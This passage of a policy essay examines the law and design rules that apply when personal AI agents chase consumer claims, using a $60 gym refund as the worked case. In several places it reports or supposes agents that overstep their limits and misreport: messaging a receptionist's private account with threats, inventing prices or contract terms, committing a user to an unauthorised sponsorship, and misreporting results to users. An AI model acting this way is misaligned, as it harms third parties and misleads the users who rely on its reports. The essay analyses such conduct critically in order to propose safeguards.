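If the receptionist learns whose agent keeps calling her about the $60, whether she can stop the calls depends on rules written mostly with debt collectors, stalkers, telemarketers and human representatives in mind. Some of these rules fit a personal agent quite well, but others don't cover it because it works for a consumer or because it is calling a business phone.

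### Seven calls in seven days

The best-known US limit on repeated calls applies to debt collectors. Under Regulation F, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a collector may not phone people repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to break this rule by phoning a person about a particular debt more than seven times in seven days, or by phoning again within seven days of a conversation about that debt.

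The second limit is much stricter than the first once somebody has answered the phone. If it applied to the woman's agent and the manager refused the refund on a Tuesday, the agent could not call the manager about it again until the following Tuesday.

Evidence can overturn either presumption. A collector who makes all seven calls in one day, or keeps calling someone who has already refused to pay, may break the rule while staying within the call limits. One who calls back immediately because the line dropped during settlement talks may have a good excuse for exceeding them. Emails and texts don't count as calls, but a broader ban on harassment covers them. In one of the CFPB's examples, seven unanswered calls in a week are acceptable alone but probably become harassment when the collector also sends multiple unsolicited emails.

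These rules usually don't cover a consumer's agent. The underlying statute, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, concerds debts that consumers owe, and in version A the gym owes the consumer. It also applies mainly to businesses that collect for others, so a person chasing her own money is not a debt collector. The law is less clear on claims between private people. If a flatmate owes the user half of an electricity bill, that may be a consumer debt, and a provider whose agents regularly chase such debts looks a little like a collection agency, though that argument appears to be untested.

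Even if the rule applied, it would not limit the total number of calls a person receives, because it only limits calls to one person about one debt. Two hundred former members with separate claims could have their agents make 1,400 unanswered calls a week to the same manager without exceeding the limit.

Another federal statute, on harassing phone calls across state lines, covers everyone. But when the calls lead to conversations, it prohibits them only if the caller made them "solely to harass", and an agent trying to get $60 has another purpose. The same problem arose with Rule 4.4(a) for lawyers.

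### A "course of conduct" in England and Wales

The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* binds consumers as well as companies. In England and Wales, section 1 prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. A person ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Two occasions are enough for a course of conduct towards one victim, but no particular number makes the conduct harassment. Anyone who can show that the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances has a defence.

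Another part of section 1 closely fits version B. It covers harassment of two or more people that is meant to persuade someone to do what "he is not under any obligation to do". One occasion per victim is then enough, under the Act's *Interpretation of this group of sections*. An agent that frightened the receptionist once and the manager once to get a goodwill payment might fall within it. Only individuals can be victims of harassment under the Act, but the gym could also apply for an injunction to stop the harassment, because section 3A allows this for anyone the harasser is trying to persuade, including a company.

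The Court of Appeal considered automated harassment in *Ferguson v British Gas* in 2009. British Gas had sent a former customer bills she said she didn't owe, and letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. She contacted the company several times without success. British Gas tried to have her claim thrown out, arguing among other things that automated systems had created the letters, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The court let the claim go ahead. The barristers' chambers 5RB notes in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* that the Act contains no defence for "accidental" harassment, and that the customer didn't have to identify a senior person who knew about the letters.

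The judges decided only that she had an arguable case, but a provider whose software threatened people in this way would still have trouble blaming the software.

*Ferguson* is also partly reassuring for providers, because conduct must be grave before it counts as harassment, as New Law Journal's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009) reports. *Crossing the Line* (Keen, 2009) traces the test to a 2006 House of Lords decision, which also made employers liable for harassment by their employees. Humphreys' *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)* quotes the central distinction, between conduct that is unattractive or even unreasonable and conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable" enough to be a crime. Ten polite emails to a refunds desk would probably be unattractive at worst. One of the *Ferguson* judges added that justified conduct is unlikely to be harassment, which helps the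 woman in version A.

Ten messages to the receptionist's personal account would be more serious, particularly if she had asked the agent to stop. But it could be hard to say who ought to have known that the messages amounted to harassment. A user who has read only "no refund yet" has little information from which a reasonable person would infer it. The provider may have a record of every message, but one that no employee has opened. The court's provisional view in *Ferguson* was that a company knows what its employees know. That doesn't settle whether a company also knows what is recorded only on a server.

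### Threats and honest claims

A threat to do something otherwise lawful can still be extortion. Extortion under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template from which many US states have borrowed, includes threats to accuse someone of a crime, to damage a business's reputation by exposing a secret, or to cause an official to act. The code gives a defence to people who honestly claim the money they demand as restitution for harm done in the circumstances to which the threat relates.

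In version A, the agent could therefore warn the gym that the user will complain to a regulator about the unpaid refund unless the gym pays. The claim and the complaint concern the same wrong. An offer to keep quiet about dirty showers would not fit the defence, even though the gym owes her $60, because the showers have nothing to do with the debt. This is close to the test taken from Berman earlier. The defence also requires an honest belief rather than a correct one, so it would protect a woman who sincerely misremembered the refund period. She would find the defence harder to rely on if her agent had read the contract and told her she was wrong.

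Some courts are stricter. In *People v. Beggs* (1918), California's Supreme Court upheld the extortion conviction of a lawyer who had threatened a man with prosecution to recover money for a client. An agent in California should not threaten the gym's owner with criminal charges, even if the debt is valid.

In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 makes it blackmail to demand money with menaces unless the person making the demand believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Someone who is owed $60 could easily believe they have reasonable grounds to demand it, but would find it difficult to believe that a message meant to frighten a receptionist at home is a proper way to reinforce the demand.

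The Model Penal Code also covers threats to inflict any other harm that would not benefit the person making the threat. Read literally, this might include an agent's announcement that it will phone every day until the gym pays. But a prosecution over $60 is hard to imagine, and an agent that phones every day without announcing it has made no threat.

All these offences depend on what a person intended or believed. If the woman reads a threatening draft and approves it, a prosecutor can argue that she intended the threat. If she typed "get my money back" and the agent composed the threat by itself, she neither made it nor knew about it, and no court can examine the beliefs of software. A civil claim against the provider might succeed, but convicting anyone would be difficult.

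### Artificial voices

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calling residential lines with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has given prior express consent or an exception applies, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). The Act also restricts non-emergency calls of this kind to mobile phones, emergency lines and certain other numbers.

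The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*). A federal trial judge could still disagree, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of this statute.

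An ordinary business landline is not on the protected list, so an agent can phone a gym's front desk in an AI voice without breaking the consent rule, but it needs consent to call the receptionist's mobile. Mobile numbers stay protected when people use them for work, so the agent also needs consent to call a dog walker who takes bookings on a mobile. A recipient can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Giving a customer your number can count as consent to related calls, but it is less clear whether printing it on a website does. This uncertainty may be why Cursor allows its users to call only people who have agreed to hear from them.

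The FCC also exempts some non-commercial calls to home landlines if the caller makes no more than three in any 30 days and respects requests to stop. A consumer's call to a private seller about a refund might well qualify. These conditions would then be among the few existing contact limits that a personal agent has to follow, though not many private sellers still have a landline.

The Act gives businesses some protection by prohibiting the use of an autodialer to occupy two or more of a business's lines at once. The Supreme Court has read "autodialer" narrowly, as equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, so an agent that looks up the gym's number is not one. If 200 agents happen to call on the same morning, they can fill every line without any of them breaking this rule.

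A 2024 FCC rule, quoted in Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*, lets someone who has consented to calls withdraw consent by "any reasonable method", so telling the agent to stop should be enough. A stronger requirement would make one request end every kind of automated call or text from the same caller, but it is on hold under a waiver that FCC staff extended in January 2026. With personal agents, it isn't obvious who the caller is. One request might cover every customer's agent if the caller is the provider, but if it is the user, as Cursor's terms suggest, a recipient has to repeat the request to each new customer's agent.

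### Telling people that they are talking to software

FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. The recipient gets a name but isn't told that the caller is software. In September 2024 the FCC published a proposed rule on AI calls that, according to its summary, includes transparency requirements. The privacy group EPIC asked the FCC to require, for some kinds of call, both AI-specific consent and an announcement at the start. A proposed rule isn't binding, so these requests only indicate what recipients may get later.

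The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It covers anyone the system talks to, including a receptionist in Dublin who has never used the product. An introduction like the one in Muse's recreated call to the Volvo dealership, which mentioned the customer but not AI, would probably break the rule unless the voice was obviously artificial.

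Article 50 is harder to apply to emails. If the agent itself exchanges emails with the gym's staff, it seems to be interacting with them directly. If it only drafts a message that the woman reads and sends, Article 50 arguably doesn't apply.

US state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses, whereas a personal agent often acts for a consumer dealing with a business. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. It doesn't cover phone calls, and a refund request probably doesn't count as a sale. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. Maine prohibits businesses from using AI chatbots in ways that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a person. None of these laws clearly requires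 a customer's agent to identify itself as AI to the clerk who answers the phone.

### Who answers for the agent

If an agent breaks one of these rules or makes a deal that nobody wanted, someone has to be held responsible. The natural place to look is agency law, which governs people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent's authority covers what the principal has told it to do and whatever it reasonably understands to be needed to do that.

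*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss didn't say which courier to use, but the choice was probably authorised because it was a reasonable way to meet the deadline.

By the same reasoning, "get my money back" presumably covers an email, a phone call and a request for a manager, but not signing the woman up for another year's membership in return for the $60. If the agent did sign her up, the gym might still hold her to the deal by showing that she had given it reason to think the agent could agree to it. This rule, called apparent authority, exists because few people would deal with representatives if principals could disown any bargain they disliked.

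Agency law also gives human representatives a reason to disclose that they are acting for someone else. A representative who conceals this becomes a party to the contract herself, since the other side had only her to rely on. An AI agent can't pay a debt and isn't deterred by the risk of one. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train their models, as part of honesty, to say that they are AIs and identify the person they represent. They warn that a court might hold developers liable for harm caused by hiding either fact.

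In the later paper, Desai and Riedl argue that courts should not treat software as a legal agent. A legal agent agrees to the role and can suffer for doing it badly, and software can do neither. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They worry fairly little about online shopping, because a purchase goes through only if the seller's systems accept the order and a bank accepts the payment.

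Those checks don't protect a receptionist, because an agent can argue with her on the phone for 20 minutes before it attempts a payment that a bank would check. Riedl and Desai recognise in their earlier paper that harm is possible when an agent negotiates before reaching such a check.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, is more sceptical still. It points out that a model's trainer, its host, the product's developer and the user all give it instructions, so it can't have the undivided loyalty that agency law expects. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would be responsible for everything the software does. It adds that this probably wouldn't work smoothly in practice, because providers can limit their duties in their terms of service and ask users to approve actions so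 that a bad outcome looks like the user's own decision.

Courts have at least been reluctant to treat software as legally responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which a chatbot promised an Air Canada customer a discount that the airline didn't offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. Air Canada was using the chatbot for its own business, however, so the case doesn't show whether an agent's user or its provider should be held responsible.

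European law is similar. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that a user is generally bound only within the authority she gave the agent, subject to apparent authority, and that people and companies, including the tool's provider, can be sued but the software cannot. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could carry proof of an agent's authority, for example to spend up to €100 for a named person. The gym could then check whether the agent represented the woman, though this would not limit how often the agent called.

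### Dividing liability between user and provider

Much of agency law is about contracts, but a harassed receptionist would sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing liability for such harms according to who controlled how the work was done. The proposal follows the rule for independent contractors, under which someone who hires a contractor for a result, and leaves the methods to them, is generally not liable if those methods are wrongful.

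Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. On Yao's approach, the man had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship. The company behind the agent may be liable if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts at its own discretion.

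If an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would free the user from all liability and treat the agent as a defective product. The message to the receptionist's personal account was still a means of getting the $60, so it is a less extreme case. The woman's liability would depend on whether she had controlled or knowingly approved the message. If she had only typed the original four words, most of the blame would fall on the provider.

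This seems right for a single unexpected message, but it awkwardly leaves a user who gives a vague instruction and never looks at the log in a better legal position than one who supervises the agent and approves a bad draft. Contractor law partly addresses this problem, since people can be liable for hiring a contractor they should have known was unfit. A similar rule could make a user liable if she learned that her agent had harassed one business and then used it to contact another.

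The provider is also the more useful defendant for the receptionist, because it has money, can change the software, and probably has the records. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep proper logs, which would help a claimant who can't see them. But placing all responsibility on the provider, as *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests, could let a user who deliberately sends an agent to torment someone escape blame.

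Under a California law known as AB 316, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a claim merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. Yao notes that courts must still divide responsibility among developers, modifiers and users. Cursor's terms make the user solely responsible for every call, but they don't settle the matter because they are a contract between Cursor and its customer, which the receptionist never signed.

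### The gym case under these rules

The gym in the table is in the United States unless otherwise noted. The results are only probable, because courts have decided very few cases about personal agents.

| What the agent does | Rule most likely to matter | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the front desk eight times in a week | Debt-collection rule | Doesn't apply, because the gym is not a consumer who owes a debt |
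| Phones the gym's landline in an AI voice | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | No consent needed |
| Phones the receptionist's mobile in an AI voice | The same Act | Unlawful without her consent |
| Warns of a complaint about the unpaid refund unless the gym pays | Extortion | Defensible in version A, and risky in version B if the user knows she has no claim |
| Offers to hide dirty showers for $60 | Extortion | Risky in both versions |
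| Invents a contract term to get the refund | Fraud | Unlawful if a responsible person knew it was false |
| Sends frightening messages to staff at home, in England | Protection from Harassment Act | Probably unlawful if serious enough |
| Sends ten polite, truthful emails to the refunds desk | None | Probably lawful in both versions |

The last row describes the conduct on which the three views of an agent's duties differed most. Suppose the manager has read the claim in version B and refused it, and the agent sends nine more emails over the next month. The telephone rules don't apply because the emails use no voice, and the federal spam law's right to opt out doesn't apply because they advertise nothing. They contain no lies or threats. An English court would probably find them tiresome rather than oppressive. In the EU, the agent might have to say that it is an AI, which takes one sentence.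 Dividing liability between the user and the provider doesn't help the gym either, because neither has broken a rule.

The result is the same if 200 agents each send ten such emails. A court would look at each user's agent separately, and none would have done much. The gym can still block the addresses, but it might then miss a valid claim.

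## Rules an agent could follow

Sending ten polite, truthful emails to a gym manager who has already refused is probably legal, so any limit has to come from something other than the law. A provider could build limits into its agent, and the gym could set terms for agents that write to it. Lawyers, debt collectors and email engineers already have rules that could be adapted for agents, though a determined user or firm could evade each of them.

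### When an agent may write again

The simplest rule against attrition lets an agent follow up only if it has something new to add or the recipient has missed a date for replying. It comes from the second of the four questions, whether a step brings a new reason or only a new burden. Before sending anything, the agent compares its draft with what it has already sent. A copy of the contract or an offer to accept a credit instead of cash would count as new, but a politer version of last week's email would not. If the gym promised an answer by Friday, the agent waits until Friday. The agent's first message should suggest a reasonable date if the gym hasn't promised one.

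A language model can always produce something new to say, so "new" has to mean something that could reasonably change the decision. The model that wrote the email is a poor judge of that. Muse already works with a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Meta presents Sentinel as a privacy and security measure, but a similar checker could block emails that add nothing new.

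A cap on contacts requires less judgement, and US debt collectors work under a similar limit. Suppose a provider allowed five contacts per claim, counting emails, calls and chats together. In the earlier invented example, an agent that pays 10 cents a contact would try 11 times without the cap. The cap would lower the user's chance of a refund only from 56 to 54 per cent, but it would cut the gym's average handling cost from about $42 to $23.

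But a cap of five contacts per claim treats every claim alike. It allows five attempts for a user with no valid claim, and it may cut off a user whose gym has answered none of her messages. An agent could also get more attempts by splitting one dispute into separate claims, such as one for the refund and another for the cancellation fee. And a gym could still receive 1,000 contacts if 200 former members each used all five.

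Under a third rule, the agent drops a claim after a clear refusal unless an outside complaint body can still hear the claim. The model in OpenAI's airline example must also report failure after a clear refusal. A refusal is clear when someone with authority has considered the claim and said no. The manager's refusal counts, unlike the receptionist's "there is no refund." In version B, where the gym owes nothing, the agent drops the claim once the manager refuses. In version A, it stops writing to the gym and offers to take the claim to the card company, a regulator or a small claims court.

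This rule gives the manager's answer a lot of weight even if she barely read the claim, so the agent should have one chance to correct a factual mistake. The rule also gives a firm a reason to refuse everybody if it knows agents will give up after one refusal.

### What the user should see

The woman in the gym case would probably have stopped her agent from messaging the receptionist's personal account if it had asked her first. One rule would therefore require an agent to get its user's approval before each escalation. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a setting that could support this, which lets a user always allow, require approval for or block each kind of action. A personal agent could treat asking for a manager, complaining to a regulator and posting a public review as separate kinds of action.

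Asking for approval too often defeats the purpose because, Anthropic says, users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives also worried that people would approve requests by reflex. In its coding product, Anthropic addresses this by showing the user the whole plan at the start, so that she can edit and approve it once. A plan for the gym might allow two emails and a phone call, and require the agent to ask her again before doing anything stronger.

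The agent has to ask its user how hard to press, because users seldom step in. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checked in about twice as often.

The agent should also show her the actual messages and replies. This didn't reduce misreporting in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but a user who has the manager's own words can at least notice when the agent misreports them. Her approval still gives the receptionist little protection.

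### Honesty, identity and the right channel

An agent should never invent urgency, a rival offer or a limit on what its user will accept. This is similar to the rule against false statements for lawyers, but it tolerates less bluffing. The agent would need a source for every factual claim it makes to the other side, such as a current advert for a competitor's price or an instruction from the user for a final position. The agent that made up cheaper internet deals on a reporter's behalf would have failed this check.

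OpenAI's written rules on deception have become firmer. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec prohibited activities including deception and hacking unless "explicitly authorized by applicable instructions", which arguably left room for a user to authorise a lie. In the revised edition's airline example, "by any means" doesn't authorise a lie. Checking sources would catch false statements, but it would miss true statements that the agent had arranged in a misleading way. It also can't establish whether the user's own story is true.

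The agent should open by saying that it is an AI and naming the person it acts for. EU law requires it to say that it is an AI, and lawyers' duties to people without a lawyer support similar disclosure. Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, but a receptionist the agent contacts isn't a user, so she has to rely on Claude's general standard of honesty.

In the gym case, the agent has to name the woman anyway so that the gym can find her account. Pattison and colleagues suggest that for tasks a person could do anonymously, such as checking a price, an agent could show that it is authorised without revealing by whom. Some businesses hang up when an agent says it is an AI, so an honest agent may win fewer refunds by phone than one that passes for a person.

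The last rule is to use a channel the recipient has published for the purpose, and not private accounts the agent can find. At the gym, that channel is the refunds address, and for a dog walker who takes bookings on her own mobile, it is the mobile. A firm could abuse this rule by publishing an address that nobody reads, so the agent should be free to try another published channel once the reply date has passed.

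### What recipients could offer

Anyone can claim to be calling for a customer. The gym could check the claim if the agent had a verified identity, a digital credential that shows who authorised it and what it may do. Pattison and colleagues think developers could extend existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one program limited access to their account on another. The payments industry has started work on something similar. Forkast (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, launched a working group on agents in April, while Visa, Mastercard and American Express each promote their own scheme.

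Payment schemes can help a shop establish that an agent may spend its user's money, but a gym can't use them to tell that a message is the fourth about one refund. The agent's credential would also need a claim number that stays the same across emails, calls and different agents. That number would also let the gym list its most persistent customers, and it could pay them off while ignoring everyone else.

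The gym could publish a form for agents' claims and promise a reasoned answer within, say, ten working days. In return, agents would stay off the phone. If 200 former members' agents each call the front desk for 20 minutes, they take up about 67 hours of staff time. Reading the same claims on forms, at three minutes each, would take ten hours and wouldn't keep anyone waiting at the desk.

The gym must face a consequence if it misses the deadline, or claims sent through the form will go unanswered too. Once the deadline passes, agents could be allowed to phone, and an outside body could treat the gym's silence as a refusal. Someone selling a used coat can't run such a system, but the marketplace could run it for her.

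### Charging for contact

A charge would make the user or the provider bear part of the handling cost. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, 1992) proposed a charge of this kind for email. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer quickly. Someone writing to a few friends would hardly notice, but someone sending a million messages would need a great deal of computing time.

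The puzzle costs the sender as much for a valid claim as for an invalid one, and nobody receives what the sender spends. It would also restrain an agent only if it were fairly expensive. If it added $1 of computing to each contact in the earlier example, the agent would still try six times.

*An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash, 2004) proposed a refundable charge. The sender attaches a small bond to the message, and the recipient returns or keeps the bond after reading. Before the recipient opens a message, the sender usually has a better idea of whether it is worth reading. A sender who expects the message to be welcome therefore risks little, while a spammer expects to lose nearly every bond.

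Suppose the gym asked for a $7 bond per contact, equal to its handling cost, and kept the bond whenever it refused. The agent in the example would stop after three contacts instead of 11. Software could manage such small sums without bothering the user. Pattison and colleagues make a similar point about paying for online articles, where having to judge whether each one is worth a small fee has long been an obstacle.

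But the bond scheme depends on recipients having a reason to return bonds for messages they wanted. Someone who keeps her friends' bonds will soon stop hearing from them. A gym would be glad to stop hearing from people it owes money, so it could refuse a valid claim and keep the $7 bond as well as the $60 it owes. It would be safer to let the gym keep a bond only when an agent repeats a claim after a reasoned refusal, and to have someone independent settle disputes over whether that happened.

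Charges also hurt poorer claimants more. A former member who needs the $60 for groceries may not have $7 to tie up for a month, and she may drop a doubtful claim that a richer member with the same evidence would pursue. Making the first contact free would help a lot. Providers could also post the bonds for later contacts themselves, which would put the cost on the companies that decide how persistent their agents are. But providers would then favour claims they expected to win, and would probably abandon free users' claims first.

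### Agents that receive threats

If gyms start using agents to answer other agents, the gyms' agents will have to deal with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogate goals as a way to make threats less damaging. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that others can threaten something harmless instead of what that person cares about.

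In one scenario, a restaurant owner declines to buy a listing from a dishonest directory company, which then threatens to spread rumours about him. Spreading them would cost the company $100. The owner could tell his agent to care as much about the company burning $100 of its own money as about the rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the company carries out this threat, the company loses $100 but the restaurant's reputation is unharmed.

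A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to a threat to burn money the same way it responds to an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Describing the surrogate goal in the model's instructions worked poorly, while further training on examples worked much better.

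Splitting the job into three separate queries also worked better than simple instructions. The model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then responds to the new version without seeing the original. A variant that trained the model for the rewriting step also worked better than simple instructions.

The researchers also checked whether burning money had started to affect the models' choices when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such situations, the three-query method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now well out of date.

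A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats but doesn't prevent extraction, because the owner's agent gives in as often as before. It works only if the company believes the agent cares about burnt money. It also does little against attrition, because a tenth phone call has taken up the receptionist's time before anyone can refuse it.

### A complete stopping rule

An agent could follow this rule for a claim to money. The cap and the time limits are guesses that a provider could adjust using its records. Emergencies would need a different rule.

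1. Read the contract and past messages before contacting anyone. Classify the claim as a debt, an arguable claim or a request for goodwill, and show the user the wording that decides it.
2. Ask the user to approve a plan that lists whom to contact, which channels to use, what steps to take and when to stop, at most 60 days away.
3. Send the claim through the channel the recipient offers. Say that an AI is writing, name the user, attach the evidence and ask for an answer within ten working days. If the request is for goodwill, say so.
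4. If no answer comes, send one reminder and allow another ten working days. If there is still no answer, stop if the request is for goodwill. Otherwise try one other published channel.
5. If the person who answers can't decide, ask once who can, and write to that person once.
6. If the person with authority refuses a goodwill request, stop. If she refuses a debt or an arguable claim, reply once at most, and only to correct a factual mistake or supply a missing document.
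7. Don't contact the recipient more than five times about one claim, counting every channel and every agent the user has. Stop sooner if the recipient asks for no more contact, the user says to stop or the end date arrives.
8. When contact ends, give the user the full exchange and a list of what remains untried. For a debt or an arguable claim, name any outside body that could decide it and what a complaint would cost, and file one only if she approves.
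9. Reopen the claim only if the recipient writes back or a new fact could change the decision.

The table follows the rule in both versions of the gym case, assuming that the gym ignores the first two emails.

| Day | Version A: the gym owes $60 | Version B: the gym owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent emails the claim with the contract attached | The agent tells the woman she has no right to a refund, and she asks it to request one as goodwill |
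| 15 | It sends a reminder | It sends a reminder |
| 29 | It phones the front desk and asks who decides, and the receptionist gives it the manager's address | It stops and reports that nobody replied |
| 30 | It writes to the manager | No contact |
| 33 | The manager says the woman cancelled too late, and the agent sends the dated cancellation notice | No contact |
| 36 | The manager refuses again, so the agent stops and asks the woman whether to dispute the charge with her card company | No contact |

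If each email takes three minutes and the call takes five, the gym spends 17 minutes on version A and six on version B. In version A, the woman has a complete file for her card company. The towel case would proceed the same way, except that the agent would have to say that its reading of the contract is disputed.

In version B, she sometimes misses a refund that further contacts would have won. That is fair, because those refunds would come mostly from managers who wanted the emails to stop.

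### What providers have adopted

Google has the clearest published limits on contact with businesses. It phones US businesses for customers who want to book an appointment, check a restaurant's waiting time or confirm a price. Google limits the number of calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. A business can opt out by saying "Please stop calling my business" or by changing a setting in its profile, and can report problems on a form.

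The opt-out covers all of Google's automated calls, so a business apparently doesn't have to repeat it to each customer's agent. But Google doesn't say how many calls it allows. The calls also only make bookings or ask questions that most businesses are happy to answer, so we can infer little from the limits about how Google would handle a dispute.

The October 2025 Model Spec came closest to a general stopping rule. OpenAI required the model and the user to agree on the scope of a task, including acceptable side effects and when the model must pause. Every scope needed a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the model had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope. The model also had to favour approaches that caused little disruption to people other than the user. A timer would eventually end the calls to the gym, but an agent could still phone every day until then.

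OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, again describes models as carefully controlling real-world side effects when they fill in details themselves. The October 2026 revision lets users override the principle on side effects. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

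Muse's users can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. They can also let permissions cover future actions. Bland, whose phone service connects to Muse, advises users to set up confirmation themselves if they want to approve calls or texts first. A user who never opens the settings may therefore not see each call before her agent makes it.

None of these published rules appears to limit how often an agent may go back to someone who has refused.

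### Who could enforce the rules

Model training suits the rules on honesty and private accounts because it can shape an agent's behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces its choice to pause instead of making assumptions. It could presumably do the same with refusals. But the wide differences between models in Pan and colleagues' negotiations suggest that training gives no guarantee.

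A provider's ordinary software is better at counting than the model is. It can block a sixth call regardless of the model's reasons, and it can keep a list of businesses that have asked for no more calls. It can also detect that 200 users are pursuing the same gym and send the gym one message listing all their claims. But the provider wants satisfied users, and it can't see what other companies' agents have sent.

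Recipients know best when they have had enough, and they can already block an agent. But they also have an interest in refusing valid claims, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide when an agent has to stop.

Law can bind every provider at once, which matters if companies lose customers by restraining their agents. A short statute could require agents to identify themselves and to treat one request to stop as covering all of a provider's users. Pattison and colleagues consider transparency the most plausible subject for legislation, and mention that Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 that is close to their own proposals. But a court is poorly suited to deciding whether the manager's refusal of $60 was clear, so providers are better placed to do most of the counting.

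### Three hard cases

A firm could exploit the stopping rule by always saying no. Suppose the gym owes $60 to each of 200 former members and refuses them all. If 60 of them complain to an outside body and win, the gym pays $3,600 and keeps $8,400. But if agents make complaining so easy that 180 former members complain and win, and the body charges the gym $20 for each case the gym loses, refusing costs the gym $14,400. Paying everyone would have cost $12,000.

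The rule therefore works against such a firm only if complaining takes the user little time or money and losing costs the firm a lot. A provider could help by recording how outside bodies decide. If they keep ruling against the gym, the agent could go to them after the gym's first refusal. If no outside body will hear a $60 claim, the woman can still post an honest review, but she won't get a refund under this rule.

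A user who runs several agents can exceed the cap without meaning to. If she gives the same errand to Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct, and each counts only its own messages, the gym may get 15 messages. OpenAI's 2025 rules required helper agents to work within the same scope as the agent that delegated to them, but no such rule binds a competitor's agent. Each agent could ask her whether another had already tried, though she might forget or lie. A shared claim number would let the gym answer once and refer later agents to that answer. The number should be different for each business, or companies could use it to find out who complains a lot.

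Competition between providers is harder to deal with. A provider that advertises the most refunds gains little from dropping the cap on valid claims, since five contacts get nearly as many refunds as 11. It gains more from pressing goodwill requests beyond the rule's limit of two contacts. If customers choose their agent by total refunds, the provider with the most restrained agent will look the worst.

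Recipients could give providers a reason to restrain their agents. A gym, for example, could answer agents that follow the rules quickly and block the others. This requires verified identity, and the gym must keep giving compliant agents quick answers. Publishing refunds won on valid claims, alongside the number of contacts made after a refusal, would also give customers a better measure than total refunds. These measures don't work when a user runs an open model on her own computer, because she has no provider to set a limit. The gym can then only block her agent or rely on the law.
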